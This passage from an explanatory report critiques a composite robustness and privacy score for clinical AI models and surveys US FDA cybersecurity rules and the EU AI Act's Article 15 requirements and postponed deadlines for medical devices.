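where each $s$ runs from 0 to 1. They stand for resistance to the single-step gradient attack, resistance to membership inference, the accuracy of predicted risks, and the distance from patients' records to the point where the model's answer changes. A score of 80 or more earns the label "production", and one from 65 to just under 80 earns "conditional".

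Because the score adds its parts together, good results on some parts can offset a very poor result on another. A model with full marks on everything except its predicted risks would score 80 and earn the top label, even if those risks were wrong by 10 percentage points on average. A model with no resistance to the gradient attack could still score 65 and be labelled "conditional".

The parts also have problems. The first part is 1 minus the drop in AUC, so a perfect model that an attack reduced to guessing would still get 0.5. The paper describes such a model as scoring near zero, which does not fit its formula. The second part uses the average success of membership inference, so it would give 0.99 in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, even though an attacker could identify ten of them almost with certainty.

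Eniolade acknowledges several limits. The score comes from his own companion paper, and nobody has independently validated it. The two models trained to resist attacks scored perfectly against the gradient attack, but that attack used a simple surrogate model, which may have been too weak to expose their flaws. The audits did not cover poisoning or deep networks, which most imaging software uses. They also tested each model alone, without a hospital's preprocessing, alert threshold or staff.

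Researchers could test whether the score predicts safety by using it to rank several clinical products and then attacking isolated copies of the complete systems. If higher-scoring products let through fewer harmful errors, the score would be useful to buyers. Until then, a hospital could have an agent run a better plan that includes the hospital's own data and software, and have a specialist check the result.

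### What American and European rules require

US rules concern cybersecurity in general more than attacks on models. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, is non-binding guidance for manufacturers. It replaced a June 2025 version, and RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* describes revisions that align it with new quality management rules. The guidance recommends threat modelling, risk assessment and cybersecurity testing. As in the work of Evtimov and colleagues, its scope extends beyond a single component, and its definition of a medical device system includes hospital networks, other connected devices and the servers that deliver updates.

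The FDA's guidance does not mandate specific technical measures, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies*, so manufacturers don't have to reach a particular robust accuracy. The binding requirements are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress enacted in December 2022, as Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) explains. Manufacturers of covered devices must have cybersecurity plans and procedures, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the devices are secure, and list the devices' software components.

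European law addresses attacks on AI, but its requirements do not apply yet. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

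Article 15 sets no numerical pass mark and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It deals with faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial robustness from robustness to natural changes, such as a shift in the data. A provider would need evidence of both, since a model can work well on a new hospital's scanners and still fail under attack. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but it is less clear how far that covers a dishonest doctor who is authorised to use the software.

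The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and until 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. A device already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hospital could therefore buy a new device in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 15, because the supplier sold the first unit of that model before the deadline.

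The requirements may also become narrower for medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, need not apply in full. Team-NB, the European association of device-certification bodies, points out in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that, for now, the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices.

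A separate proposal to revise the device regulations would change that by moving medical devices to another part of the Act, where the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*). The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that AI-specific safeguards would then no longer apply systematically unless the Commission reintroduced them. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).
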